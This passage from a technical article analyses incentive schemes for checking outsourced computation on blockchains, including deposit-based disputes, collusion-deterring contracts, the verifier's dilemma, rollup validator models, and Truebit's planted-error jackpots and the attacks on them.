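The accomplices take back a fraction *A*/*N* of the reward, so the group loses (1 − α*A*/*N*)*D*. This has to be at least η*D*, which gives the ceiling:

α ≤ (1 − η)*N*/*A*, and never more than 1.

Suppose the deposit is again 880. Re-running the job costs a challenger 100 and the dispute another 10, so *C* is 110. Two of the five challengers are the solver's accomplices, and the designer wants fraud to cost at least 70% of the deposit. α must then be at least 550/880, or 62.5%, to cover the challengers' costs, and at most 0.3 × 5/2, or 75%, to limit what the accomplices recover. At α = 70%, each challenger receives 123 and the contract burns 264. The accomplices recover 246, so they and the solver together lose 634, or 72% of the deposit.

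Most existing dispute systems pay only the challenger whose valid challenge counts as first, and Lee and colleagues find that this generally fails. If the solver sells the first position, its accomplices can outbid everyone because their payments go back to the solver they are working with. Honest challengers then never win and always lose what they spent on checking. If the operators who assemble the blockchain's blocks sell the position, the accomplices no longer get their money back, but competition still drives the price up to almost the full reward. Challengers have already paid to check the answer by then, so even the winner loses money.

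If the order is random and free, each challenger has a one in *N* chance of winning. Every challenger pays to check, but only the winner pays for a dispute, so α*D* has to cover *N* times the checking cost plus the cost of one dispute. With enough challengers, this exceeds what the ceiling allows, and the only solution is a larger deposit.

Paying every valid challenger removes the reason to compete for first place and gives an honest challenger a definite share instead of a chance of winning. Lee and colleagues also argue that this design scales better, because a deposit of *AC*/(1 − η) is enough however many honest challengers join. But their formulas also require a deposit of at least *NC*, since α cannot exceed 1, so the required deposit eventually grows with the number of challengers. With three accomplices and the figures above, a deposit of 1,100 works for seven to ten challengers,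 and each further one adds 110. With one winner and random order, seven challengers would need a deposit of only about 1,014, because they share the cost of one dispute. The main advantage of paying everyone is that it still works when someone can sell or manipulate the order of challenges.

The result also depends on accomplices being a minority, which an anonymous network cannot guarantee. In the example with five challengers and α = 70%, a solver that registers five more accounts doubles the number of shares. Each honest challenger's share falls from 123 to 62, well below its costs. (Truebit's rewards for finding planted errors shrink as claims multiply, to discourage this kind of flooding.)

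Lee and colleagues also assume that the dispute has a single stage, that every participant knows all the payoffs, and that the blockchain has room for every valid challenge before the window closes. If space is limited, early positions become valuable again. Some rollups are replacing the step-by-step search with a single cryptographic proof of fraud, and Lee and colleagues warn that this turns the dispute into a race. A dishonest solver can start preparing the proof before it posts the false result, while an honest challenger can start only afterwards.

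The guarantee to honest challengers applies only when the result is false. A challenger who checks a correct result still pays for the check and can't be repaid from the deposit, because the solver keeps it.

### Making collusion worth betraying

A buyer can also hire two workers for the same job and compare their answers. If the answers match, the buyer pays both workers and doesn't need a challenger. But the workers could agree to give the same false answer. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed contracts that make each worker afraid to propose such an agreement. They used only two workers because they estimated that moving to the cloud saves a company between 50% and 69% of its computing costs, and paying three clouds would use up most or all of those savings.

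Their first contract, the Prisoner's contract, takes a deposit *D* from each worker. If the answers differ or one is missing, the buyer calls in a trusted arbitrator, who recomputes the whole job for a fee *h*. A worker that gave a wrong answer loses its deposit. If the other worker was right, it gets its fee and a bonus of *D* − *h* from the cheat's deposit. (A verification game could take the arbitrator's place, which would make *h* much smaller.)

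Suppose each worker's fee is 120, computing the answer costs 100, each deposit is 880 and the arbitrator's fee is 250. Two honest workers make 20 each. If they both submit the same invented answer, they make 120 each. But if one expects the other to submit the invented answer, it can make 120 − 100 + 880 − 250 = 650 by computing the right one. If it expects the other to be honest, cheating would cost it its deposit of 880. Honesty is the better choice either way, provided that the deposit exceeds the computing cost plus the arbitrator's fee (*D* > *k* + *h*), which is 350 here.

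This works as long as the workers can't make binding promises to each other. Dong and colleagues show that a second smart contract, the Colluder's contract, solves that problem for them. A leader proposes the false answer and offers the follower a bribe *b*. Both lock up a further deposit *t*, and a worker that breaks the agreement forfeits it to the other. The bribe has to be less than the cost of computing, or the leader would do better by working honestly. The deposit has to satisfy

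*t* > (*R* − *k* + *D* − *h*) + *D* − *b*,

so that keeping to the agreement pays better whatever the other worker does. With a bribe of 50, *t* has to be more than 1,480. At 1,500, the leader makes 70 and the follower 170 from colluding, both more than the 20 they would make honestly. A follower that breaks the agreement and computes the right answer now loses 850.

The buyer's reply is the Traitor's contract. It offers immunity and a reward to the first worker that reports the collusion. The order of events matters:

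1. The leader signs the Colluder's contract and locks up its money.
2. Before signing, the follower reports the plan to the buyer and signs the Traitor's contract. It puts up 250 to cover the arbitrator's fee in case the report is false, and the buyer puts up *R* + 2*D* − *h*, which is 1,630.
3. The follower signs the Colluder's contract.
4. The follower submits the agreed false answer under the Prisoner's contract, so it has kept its promise to the leader. It submits the correct answer under the Traitor's contract.
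5. The buyer calls the arbitrator, who finds that both workers gave a false answer under the Prisoner's contract. Both lose their deposits there, but the follower receives the 1,630.

The follower loses 880 under the Prisoner's contract, receives 50 from the bribe and 1,630 from the buyer, and spends 100 computing the answer. Its net gain is 700, compared with 170 if it had colluded and stayed silent. The leader loses 930. The buyer collects two deposits, pays the arbitrator and the follower, and gets a correct answer at a net cost of 120, the same as hiring one honest worker.

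| Contracts in force | What the workers do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's | Both compute honestly | 20 | 20 |
| Prisoner's | Both submit the same false answer | 120 | 120 |
| Prisoner's | Leader cheats, follower is honest | −880 | 650 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Both submit the false answer | 70 | 170 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | Follower breaks the agreement and is honest | 620 | −850 |
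| All three | Follower submits the false answer and reports it | −930 | 700 |

A leader that foresees this won't propose collusion, so both workers compute honestly and earn 20. A worker that falsely accuses an honest partner forfeits the 250 and loses 230 overall. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work is the only equilibrium of the full game under their three conditions on *D*, *b* and *t*. They also ran the contracts on Ethereum, where each cost less than a dollar in fees in 2017. That test measured only running costs, so the prediction about behaviour rests on the proof. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) later reused the Traitor's contract in a protocol for finding the items that private lists have in common.

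### When betrayal stops paying

The proof assumes that money flows only among the buyer, the two workers and the arbitrator. Suppose a rival of the buyer promises the follower 9,000 if the false answer is accepted. Staying silent is now worth 9,170 to the follower, and reporting is still worth 700. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposits, which also raises the traitor's reward. To make reporting worthwhile again, each deposit would have to be more than *k* + *h* + 9,000, which is 9,350 here. As with a single solver, the buyer would need to know about the bribe to set the deposits high enough.

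The workers can also write a better collusion agreement. Dong and colleagues argue that countering the Traitor's contract is pointless, because once the arbitrator steps in, a worker's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But they overlook penalties that the workers impose on each other. The follower signs the Traitor's contract on a public blockchain, so a revised Colluder's contract could seize the deposit of any worker that signs it. A follower that reported would then lose its 1,500 deposit and the bribe, ending up 850 down, so silence would again be the better choice. To prevent this, the buyer would have to find a way to keep reports secret.

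Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, show that this is a general problem. Designers usually predict how people will behave under a contract by considering only the moves it allows. On a blockchain, participants can deploy further contracts that commit them to moves they would otherwise never make, and such threats can change everyone else's best choice. The paper compares two published contracts for online sales that do nearly the same job. One was resistant to such side contracts, but the other let a seller force a buyer to reject goods that had arrived and so lose a deposit. Testing for resistance is feasible for two-player games in which each player sees every earlier move, but computationally intractable in general.

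Dong and colleagues analyse a single job and leave repeated dealings for future work. Workers that meet on many jobs can punish a traitor by refusing to work with it later, and a steady income from collusion may be worth more than a single reward of 700.

The contracts fail if one owner controls both workers, and two copies of the same AI model might behave similarly even without a common owner. Dong and colleagues assume that each worker looks after its own profit, which is reasonable for two competing cloud companies but hard to verify for two anonymous accounts. A single owner has no use for a Colluder's contract, because it doesn't need to bribe or threaten itself. Reporting would bring it 700 on one account and cost it 930 on the other. Honest work earns it 40 in total, while submitting the same invented answer twice earns it 240, and the buyer sees only two matching answers.

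## Why checking does not pay when nobody cheats

The deposit of 880 deters a solver only if somebody checks at least 10% of the answers. A check costs 100, and a checker can earn that back only by finding a wrong answer. If the deposit stops the solver from cheating, the checker loses 100 on every check and stops checking, which makes cheating safe again. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015).

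Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a blockchain. A miner earns new coins by being first to solve a puzzle, but is also supposed to check other miners' transactions without pay. Checking a simple payment takes almost no time, but checking a smart contract can take far more work. Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that a miner who does this work falls behind in the race, while one who skips it may build on a block that everyone else rejects, which makes the new block worthless. Luu and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit either choice, by wasting the computing power of miners who check or by getting miners who don't to accept false results.

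### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

Early on 4 July 2015, a stricter rule for signature formats took effect in Bitcoin, after miners had signalled support for it in 95% of recent blocks. Shortly afterwards, a small miner that had not upgraded produced an invalid block. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were extending new blocks without fully checking them, and they built on this one. The invalid branch grew to six blocks and lasted 100 minutes. Another invalid branch, three blocks long, followed the next evening. The miners responsible had signalled that they would enforce the new rule, and several large ones lost more than $50,000 in income.

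The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd (2015) explained on the same day that skipping the checks gained miners between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which mattered because their profit margins were thin. He added that any invalid block would have had the same effect.

A week later, Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, imagined a miner named Charlie the Cheapskate, who saves money by not checking blocks while everyone else checks them. If all miners reason like Charlie, nobody checks. Nobody can tell how many miners skip the check, because skipping it leaves no evidence until an invalid block appears. Garzik (2015) replied that the miners who had built on invalid blocks had been punished with lost income. But skipping the check saves time on every block and loses income only when a block is invalid.

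Nobody was trying to cheat in July 2015, but Wilcox pointed out that an attacker could cause the same problem on purpose. A miner could give up one block reward by putting an invalid transaction in its block, and then earn more on the valid branch while competitors that had not checked the block worked on a worthless one.

### The inspection game

Jain and colleagues suggested changing Bitcoin so that miners could challenge bad blocks, with rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms. However, a reward for finding errors attracts checkers only if they expect errors. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* is a forum summary of a post by Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. The summary compares such rewards to paying police officers per crime solved, which would leave a peaceful town with no police.

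Game theorists call this kind of situation an inspection game. In the running example, suppose that a checker who finds a wrong answer receives half the deposit, or 440, and ignore the small cost of the dispute itself. The payoffs are:

| | Checker checks | Checker doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver is honest | Solver 20, checker −100 | Solver 20, checker 0 |
| Solver invents an answer | Solver −880, checker 340 | Solver 120, checker 0 |

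No cell of this table is stable. If the solver is honest, the checker does better by not checking. If the checker doesn't check, the solver does better by cheating. Checking then becomes worthwhile, which makes honesty worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other no reason to change.

Let *q* be the probability that the answer is wrong. A check costs 100 and brings in 440*q* on average, so the checker is indifferent when *q* = 100/440, or about 23%. In general, with checking cost *C* and a share α of the deposit *D* as the reward,

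*q* = *C* / (α*D*).

The solver is indifferent between cheating and being honest when the probability of detection, *p*, equals the honesty threshold of 10%. A wrong answer is accepted when the solver cheats, which has probability *q*, and nobody checks. The probability of both is *q*(1 − *p*) = 0.227 × 0.9, or about 20%.

If solvers cheated more than 23% of the time, checking would be profitable and attract more checkers, which would make cheating less attractive. If they cheated less often, checkers would leave. At the equilibrium, the checker breaks even and the solver earns an average of 20 per job, the same as it would for honest work.

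Each side's rate depends on the other side's costs and rewards. If the cost of checking doubled, checkers would still check 10% of answers, but solvers would cheat twice as often. Burning half the deposit, instead of paying all of it to the checker, would also double the cheating rate.

A larger deposit reduces cheating but also reduces checking:

| Deposit | Answers checked | Answers wrong | Wrong and accepted |
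|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 10% | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| 9,880 | 1% | 2.02% | 2.00% |
| 99,880 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

With fee *R* and computing cost *k*, the last column is

*C*/(α*D*) × (*R* + *D* − *k*)/(*R* + *D*).

Neither factor can be zero while checking costs something and the deposit is finite. Reducing accepted errors to one in a million would require the solver to deposit about 200 million for a job that pays 120.

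### Almost safe, or not safe at all

In *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, Li derives the same cheating rate, the cost of monitoring divided by the reward, in a model meant to cover rollups and several other blockchain systems that rely on deposits. Li concludes that such systems can't be completely secure if all participants are rational and selfish. Users must either accept some successful attacks or assume that some participants will act against their own interests.

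Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study almost the same game and come to a more comfortable conclusion. Their checker also has a deposit, *L*, and loses it if a false claim gets through. The solver gains *U* from a successful fraud, which in a rollup could be everything its users have deposited. They let the checker receive the solver's whole deposit, and find that

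- the solver cheats with probability *C*/(*D* + *L*),
- the checker checks with probability *U*/(*D* + *U*), and
- a false claim gets through with probability *CD*/((*D* + *L*)(*D* + *U*)).

In one example, a rollup holds $1 billion, the solver deposits $1 million, the checker deposits $100,000 and checking costs $1. The probability of failure is then about one in a billion per claim. At one claim an hour, a theft would succeed about once in 125,000 years.

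The two conclusions differ mainly because of the cost of checking. In this rollup, the solver's deposit is a million times the cost of a check, while in the running example it is less than nine times. A job that costs 100 to check would need a deposit of 100 million to reach the same ratio. The rollup's safety therefore doesn't extend to large computations, where a check can cost as much as the job.

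The low failure rate also depends on checkers knowing how often solvers cheat. In the rollup example, the solver makes about one false claim in 1.1 million, or one every 125 years at one claim an hour. No checker could learn that rate from experience, and a checker who guessed slightly too low would have no financial reason to check.

A system with more to steal fails less often, because it takes more checking to offset the greater temptation to cheat. If the solver in the running example could gain another 9,000 from outside, the detection rate would rise to 91%, and the share of wrong answers accepted would fall from 20% to 2%. This assumes that checkers know about the 9,000, since a secret bribe would give them no reason to check more. The average loss per claim still grows with the amount at stake, but in Mamageishvili and Felten's model it never exceeds the cost of one check.

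A larger deposit can also make failure more likely. The failure probability rises with *D* until *D* reaches √(*UL*), then falls. In the rollup example, √(*UL*) is $10 million. Raising the solver's deposit from $1 million to $10 million would increase the failure rate from 0.91 to 0.98 per billion claims, because the drop in checking would outweigh the drop in cheating. A deposit of $1 billion would reduce the rate only to 0.5. A summary on Arbitrum's research forum, *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, lists a larger deposit among the ways to reduce failures without mentioning that it can also increase them. In the running example the checker has no deposit, so *L* is zero and raising *D* always makes failure less likely.

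Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, sets a stricter standard, under which a system counts as secure only if the intended behaviour is its only equilibrium and involves no randomising. Optimistic rollups meet this standard if checking is free, because the checker always knows whether a claim is true, so the solver stays honest and nobody needs to challenge. They no longer meet it once checking has even a small cost.

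Landis also lets a checker challenge blindly, without checking first, and lose its own deposit if the claim was true. In her worked example, both deposits are equal, a check costs 1/24 of a deposit, and a successful fraud earns 24 times the deposit. The equilibrium she gives, in which the solver is honest only 67 times in 96 (about 70%), does not hold. At that rate a blind challenge loses money on average and a check makes money, so the checker would always check and the solver would stop cheating. A theorem in *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) gives a proper equilibrium for the same figures. The solver cheats one time in 12, the checker checks 24 times in 25, and one claim in 300 is false and accepted. Landis's main conclusion still holds, but the problem is much smaller than in her example.

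Blind challenges are also less useful in a step-by-step dispute than in her model, because a challenger who hasn't run the program is unlikely to win. For this reason, Liu and Zeng leave blind challenges out of their analysis of several checkers.

The dilemma arises because checkers decide each time whether a check is worth the money. A buyer who could commit to re-running a random 11% of jobs would make honesty the solver's best choice, at an average cost of 11 per job. Landis considers having a smart contract make the random checks, but if fraud is worth 24 times the deposit, the contract would have to check more than 96% of claims, which would save very little.

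### Why more checkers can each do less

Inviting more people to check seems an obvious remedy. But the solver responds to the probability that at least one of them checks, and in equilibrium this stays at the level where cheating just breaks even. If *n* people check independently, each needs to do so only with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

They also have to share the reward when more than one of them finds the error. Each check is worth less, so wrong answers have to be more common before anyone will pay for one. With the outside benefit of 9,000, and no deposit from the checkers, the figures are:

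| Checkers | Each one checks | At least one checks | Answers wrong | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 23% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% | 35% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 38% | 91% | 48% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 21% | 91% | 53% | 4.8% |

Mamageishvili and Felten find the same pattern in their rollup. A single checker checks 99.9% of claims, while each of 12 checkers checks only about 44%. The chance that all 12 miss a false claim is still about 0.1%, but false claims become almost six times as common, so failures do too. (The paper's text gives a far higher failure rate for 12 checkers, which doesn't follow from its formula.) They recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case of breakdowns. If a lone checker goes offline, every false claim gets through, whereas losing two of 12 without the others noticing raises the chance of missing a false claim to only about 0.3%.

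Li finds a worse possibility, in which a large group of checkers does nothing and every solver cheats. This result assumes that all the checkers act alike. If five checkers in the running example all found the same error, each would receive 88, less than the 100 it spent. But if four of them stayed idle, the fifth could check and make a profit of 340. Liu and Zeng criticise Li's assumption and prove that when checkers decide independently, there is no equilibrium in which all of them are idle.

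Liu and Zeng find equilibria in which some checkers never check and the rest check some of the time. Among these equilibria, those with fewer active checkers have smaller losses to fraud, which agrees with Mamageishvili and Felten. But Liu and Zeng also recommend registering more checkers, which seems to contradict them. The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about fines. In Liu and Zeng's model, a checker who endorses a false claim pays a fine only if another checker exposes it, so a lone checker never faces one. Adding checkers creates a risk of being fined, and if the fine is large enough, this risk outweighs the smaller share of the reward. Mamageishvili and Felten assume that the fine is small.

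### Who might check anyway

These models include only the reward for catching a cheat, but real participants may have other reasons to check. *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers four groups that defenders of rollups expect to check: holders of the rollup's tokens, developers with applications on it, altruists, and intermediaries who pay out withdrawals early. The post concludes that only the intermediaries have a convincing reason to do so.

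Token holders and developers lose money if a fraud succeeds, so they have a reason to check even without a reward. Li's model adds this potential loss to the checker's reward. If a checker in the running example would lose 1,000 from an accepted wrong answer, the cheating rate falls from 23% to 100/1,440, or about 7%, but not to zero.

The improvement shrinks when many people have something to lose, because each can rely on the others. Suppose a developer has 1,000 at stake and others would catch a false answer 91% of the time. Even if the developer knew the answer was false, doing nothing would cost it only 90 on average, less than the price of a check. Sheng, Rana and colleagues, who designed a scheme to reward people for watching rollups, also see no guarantee that applications with money at stake will monitor claims consistently.

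Intermediaries can't rely on others in this way. An intermediary pays a withdrawing user immediately, for a fee, and collects the money from the rollup once the dispute window has closed. If the withdrawal rests on a false claim, an honest challenger will get it cancelled, which protects the rollup but means the intermediary loses what it paid out. The intermediary therefore has to check the claim itself before paying.

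An intermediary that advances money to people withdrawing early will check a claim only when the expected loss is greater than the cost of checking. If a check costs 100 and the advance is 10,000, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 1%. For an advance of one million, the threshold is 0.01%. The forum post accepts that a very cautious intermediary might check every time. But an intermediary that finds fraud can protect itself by refusing the advance, and the rollup benefits only if the intermediary also challenges the claim. It probably would, since it has already done most of the work and could earn the reward. This protection exists only where people want to withdraw money early, so it doesn't help someone who has bought a single computation.

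Altruists exist, and Mamageishvili and Felten expect them to make real systems safer than their calculations suggest. The forum post quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who thought small rollups could rely on altruism but larger ones needed a more explicit argument. In the running example, an altruist who reliably checks more than 10% of answers keeps the solver honest. One who checks only 5% achieves very little, because paid checkers then check less and the overall detection rate stays at 10%.

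A dependable altruist also causes the paid checkers to leave, since there is no longer any fraud to find. Everyone's safety then depends on one volunteer, and nobody can tell if that volunteer quietly stops. Li similarly argues that participants who can monitor at no cost because of some side benefit become trusted parties, which these systems were supposed to do without. He reports that Arbitrum's documentation had come to assume at least one well-behaved checker, and that the manual for one of Ethereum's main programs described watching for certain punishable offences as altruistic.

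The dispute protocol needs only one checker, but that checker still needs a reason to spend money on checking. The lone checker in the running example has no competitors and still leaves 90% of answers unchecked. The system can't count on outsiders to check the rest. Mamageishvili and Felten consider an outsider who makes no deposit and collects a reward only when the regular checker has missed a fraud. Even if the reward includes the regular checker's forfeited deposit, the outsider never checks, because the regular checker finds most of the frauds first.

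The good record of optimistic rollups is weak evidence on this question. Landis observed in 2023 that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because existing rollups had not opened the solver's role to strangers. An operator with a reputation and a business to lose has reasons to be honest even if nobody checks.

A system can also let checkers earn money when nobody cheats. Mamageishvili and Felten note that constant checking would be worthwhile if the system's designer posted false claims often enough, and *Looking for Attention* (2025) works out when random tests of checkers' attention would also make it worthwhile.

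## Paying challengers through planted errors and proofs of execution

Truebit's designers wanted checkers to earn money even when every solver is honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that paying people for checking gives them no reason to check properly, because someone who reports "no error" without running the program sends the same message as someone who ran it. Higher pay doesn't change that. Paying only for errors does reward real work, since a challenger has to win the dispute, but it brings back the verifier's dilemma.

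Truebit's solution is to pay challengers for finding errors and to plant some for them to find, an idea that Teutsch and Reitwießner credit to Vitalik Buterin and Vlad Zamfir. The protocol occasionally requires a solver, in secret, to submit a wrong answer, called a forced error. Anyone who challenges it wins a jackpot. The solver keeps its deposit, and the buyer still receives the correct answer.

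On average, one job in 1,000 has a forced error. In the running example a check costs 100, so a lone checker who expects no other errors needs a jackpot of at least 100,000 to break even. Checking then covers its cost even if no solver ever cheats. Unlike the inspection game, this game can therefore have an equilibrium in which solvers are always honest and checkers keep checking.

### Keeping the error secret

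The scheme fails if people can predict forced errors. Solvers would take only the jobs that have them, and checkers would ignore the other 999 in every 1,000. Truebit therefore chooses which jobs get forced errors by combining two random numbers, one that the solver keeps secret and one that nobody knows until the solver has committed to its answers.

1. Before taking a job, the solver picks a secret random number *r* and publishes its hash.
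2. The buyer posts the job, the fee and a surcharge that goes into the jackpot fund. A lottery picks one of the solvers that bid.
3. The solver computes the answer and publishes two hashes, one of the correct answer and one of a wrong answer.
4. Miners add the next block to the blockchain. The solver hashes *r* together with that block's hash, and a result below a fixed threshold means a forced error.
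5. The solver names one of its two hashes as its answer. It must name the wrong one if there is a forced error and the correct one otherwise.
6. Checkers run the job and compare their own result with the named hash. To challenge, a checker publishes the hash of an even number and reveals the number after the deadline. A checker who found nothing wrong can publish the hash of an odd number, which makes real challenges harder to spot and copy.
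7. If nobody has challenged, the solver reveals *r* and the answer and collects its fee. If somebody has, the solver reveals *r*. When *r* confirms a forced error, the solver also reveals the correct answer and the challengers receive the jackpot. Otherwise the two sides play the verification game.

The wrong answer doesn't have to look plausible, because the solver never reveals it. The solver earns no fee for a forced error, but Teutsch and Reitwießner expect it to challenge itself from another account and claim part of the jackpot. This gives it a reason to keep the forced error secret, since anyone it told could claim a share too.

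Truebit allows only one solver per job. If two solvers worked on the same job and one had a forced error, an observer could see that their answers differed and challenge both without running the computation, losing one deposit but winning a jackpot.

### What the jackpots cost

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the surcharge would need to be 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the job. For the job that costs 100, the buyer would pay 500 to 5,000 on top of the fee of 120. The upper figure is about what a cryptographic proof would add at the overhead Solberg reached for inference in 2026. Teutsch and Reitwießner say experiments are needed to find the exact rate, partly because people may demand extra pay for irregular income. Someone who checks 1,000 jobs spends 100,000 and still has a 37% chance of never encountering a forced error.

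Truebit also caps each jackpot at a third of the fund, so that one payout can't empty it. A jackpot of 100,000 therefore needs a fund of 300,000. Jackpots grow in proportion to the difficulty of the job, because otherwise checkers would choose only easy jobs. A job that costs a million would need a jackpot of a billion and a fund of three billion, so the size of the fund limits how large a job Truebit can secure.

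*Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, 2019) describes a further weakness of a fund held in Truebit's own token, which it calls a jackpot spiral. If the token loses value, the fund can no longer support the largest jobs. Applications that depend on those jobs stop working, demand for the token falls, and more jobs become too large for the fund. The paper proposes creating new tokens to pay each reward instead of keeping a fund.

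Solvers' deposits must exceed the average jackpot payout per job plus the cost of a dispute. Otherwise a wealthy group could submit nonsense for every job, challenge itself and wait for a forced error. With a deposit of 880, the group would lose about 880,000 over 1,000 jobs to win one jackpot of 100,000.

### One challenger under several names

If challengers shared a fixed jackpot equally, each would have a reason to register several times. Truebit discourages this by reducing the payout as the number of challenges, *k*, rises. The formula is

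*J* / 2^(*k* − 1),

where *J* is the jackpot for a single challenge. However, Teutsch and Reitwießner use it in two different ways. In their step-by-step protocol each challenger receives this amount, while in their security analysis it is the most that all challengers together may receive. Teutsch and colleagues later describe it as a total that challengers split equally. The difference matters to a challenger who is thinking of using several names. With *J* at 100,000, that person would earn:

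| Names used | No rival, amount paid to each name | No rival, amount split | One rival, amount paid to each name | One rival, amount split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 16,667 |
| 3 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 37,500 | 9,375 |

If every name receives the full amount, a challenger who wants to drive competitors away can add a second name at no cost, which cuts the rival's earnings from 50,000 to 25,000. If the names split the amount, a second name always reduces the challenger's own income, though by only 9% against nine rivals.

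The rule penalises several honest strangers as well as one person using several names, because the two cases look the same. When the solver claims its share of a forced error and one outside checker also challenges, each receives a quarter of *J*. *J* must then be 400,000, not 100,000, to cover the checker's costs. If six people check the same job, each receives *J*/192, even if the solver makes no claim. For jobs that cost 100, paying each checker 100,000 would require a *J* of 19.2 million and a fund of 57.6 million.

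### The estimate of 99% detection

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that checkers would catch a false answer more than 99% of the time. They assume that the surcharge pays for six checkers per job and that the attacker controls at most one in six, which leaves an average of five honest checkers per job. With *n* jobs open at once, there are 5*n* honest checkers, and each picks a job at random. The chance that they all miss a particular job is

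(1 − 1/*n*)^(5*n*) < e^(−5) ≈ 0.7%.

At that detection rate, a deposit of 880 would be enough to deter a solver who could gain up to about 130,000 from outside the contract by cheating.

The calculation depends mostly on there being five honest checkers per job. With two, the detection rate falls to about 86%, and with one, to 63%. If a job costs 100, six checks cost 600, so a surcharge at the low end of the estimated range wouldn't cover them. The calculation also assumes that checkers never make the same mistake and that they choose at random.

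Random choice is meant to stop an attacker from scaring checkers off. The attacker works as an ordinary checker until it finds a forced error, then challenges it 100 times. It loses none of its deposits, because all 100 challenges are correct, but the payout shrinks to almost nothing and the other checkers conclude that checking doesn't pay. Once they leave, the attacker submits a false answer to a job of its own. Teutsch and Reitwießner answer that checkers should ignore such episodes, estimate their income from the number of registered checkers and open jobs, and keep choosing at random.

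A public threat may achieve the same thing more cheaply. An attacker announces that it will challenge every forced error in a certain type of job about 100 times, so anyone who believes the threat has no reason to check those jobs. Teutsch and colleagues note that several people found versions of this attack, including the designers of Arbitrum. They propose drawing a fixed number of participants at random for each job, making one the solver and the rest checkers, and paying them all equally. Extra challenges then can't dilute anyone's pay, although an attacker who registers more accounts will be drawn more often.

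### Other attacks and their patches

Zack Lawrence noticed that a solver can publish *r* early. In 999 cases out of 1,000, this proves that there is no forced error, so checkers lose their incentive to check and a false answer can get through. To deter this, the protocol gives half of the solver's deposit to whoever reports the leak. It burns the other half so that the solver can't recover the full deposit by reporting itself. The protocol then discards the answers and draws a new solver.

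The same penalty protects against an attack that Clément Lesaege described, in which the solver pays miners to throw away any block whose hash doesn't produce a forced error. The miners need *r* to know which blocks to discard, and a miner who has *r* can report the solver.

Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found a gap in the last step of the protocol. A solver could commit to two wrong answers and wait for a forced error. The checkers would then collect the jackpot for the first answer and have little reason to examine the second, which the buyer would receive as correct. The patch makes each checker commit, before knowing which answer the solver has named, to challenging the first, the second or both. The attack was already expensive, because the solver loses its deposit whenever there is no forced error and would give up about 1,000 deposits, or 880,000, for each success.

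Lesaege also warned that a group could keep payouts small by challenging each forced error many times, let the fund grow, and then collect one large jackpot. Truebit's designers responded by setting an absolute limit on the payout.

Teutsch and colleagues also describe a gambling strategy. A buyer publishes only the hash of a job's input, so nobody else can run the job, and acts as its own solver and checker. It buys jobs of size 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling until a forced error occurs. The jackpot is about 1,000 times the price of the last job, which more than covers what the buyer spent on all of them. The researchers argue that forced errors must be rare enough to make this strategy too expensive. After 30 doublings, the buyer has spent more than a billion times its first stake, with only a 3% chance of having met a forced error.

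The buyer can also raise the price in much smaller steps than doubling. If the jackpot is 1,000 times the price and the buyer raises the price by 0.2% with each job, the jackpot from a forced error returns about twice what the buyer has spent. After 3,000 jobs, the buyer has a 95% chance of having met a forced error, and has spent about 200,000 times its first stake. It loses all of that if its money runs out before a forced error arrives, so the profit isn't guaranteed.

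Most of these attacks exploit the prize meant to attract honest checkers. Teutsch and Reitwießner themselves call the attraction of forced errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel".

### Regular pay for several solvers

Koch and Reitwießner (2018) soon proposed dropping the jackpots. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, they argue that participants can hardly predict whether checking will be profitable, and that people generally prefer a steady income to a larger but uncertain one. In their version, the buyer hires two or more solvers, drawn at random from a pool, and pays each the same fee. If their answers differ, they play verification games until one answer is left. Each solver has to submit an answer, unlike a checker in the original Truebit, who could stay silent without doing any work.

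To stop solvers from copying one another, the protocol requires a proof of independent execution, an idea from Justin Drake. While running the job, each solver hashes every intermediate state together with its own secret and builds a Merkle tree from the results. The root of the tree determines which leaf the solver must open, so a solver can't prepare just that leaf in advance. Anyone who learns a solver's secret can claim half of its deposit. A solver that lets another party run the job must give that party its secret and trust it not to claim the money.

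An attacker can get a false answer accepted only if it controls every solver drawn for the job. If it owns a sixth of the accounts, its chance of success is at most 2.8% with two solvers and less than 0.5% with three. Koch and Reitwießner conclude that three solvers give about the same security as one solver and six checkers in the original design. Three solvers at 120 each would cost the buyer 360, plus the cost of the extra hashing, compared with at least 620 under the surcharge. However, an attacker that owns half the accounts would succeed one time in eight with three solvers.

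They also allow outside challengers, and argue that collusion can't last because any conspirator could challenge the false answer from a secret account. Their reward formula doesn't support this when there are two solvers. A conspirator who did this would collect 880 as a challenger but lose its 880 deposit as a solver, while staying silent would earn it the fee of 120. With three solvers, it would collect 1,320, for a net gain of 440 before the cost of finding the right answer.

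The proof of independent execution also doesn't stop a single owner with several accounts from running the job once and building a separate tree for each account. The owner has no reason to report itself. Random selection limits the savings. An owner with a sixth of the accounts would have two or more of the three places on only about 7% of jobs.

### Fining checkers who miss the planted error

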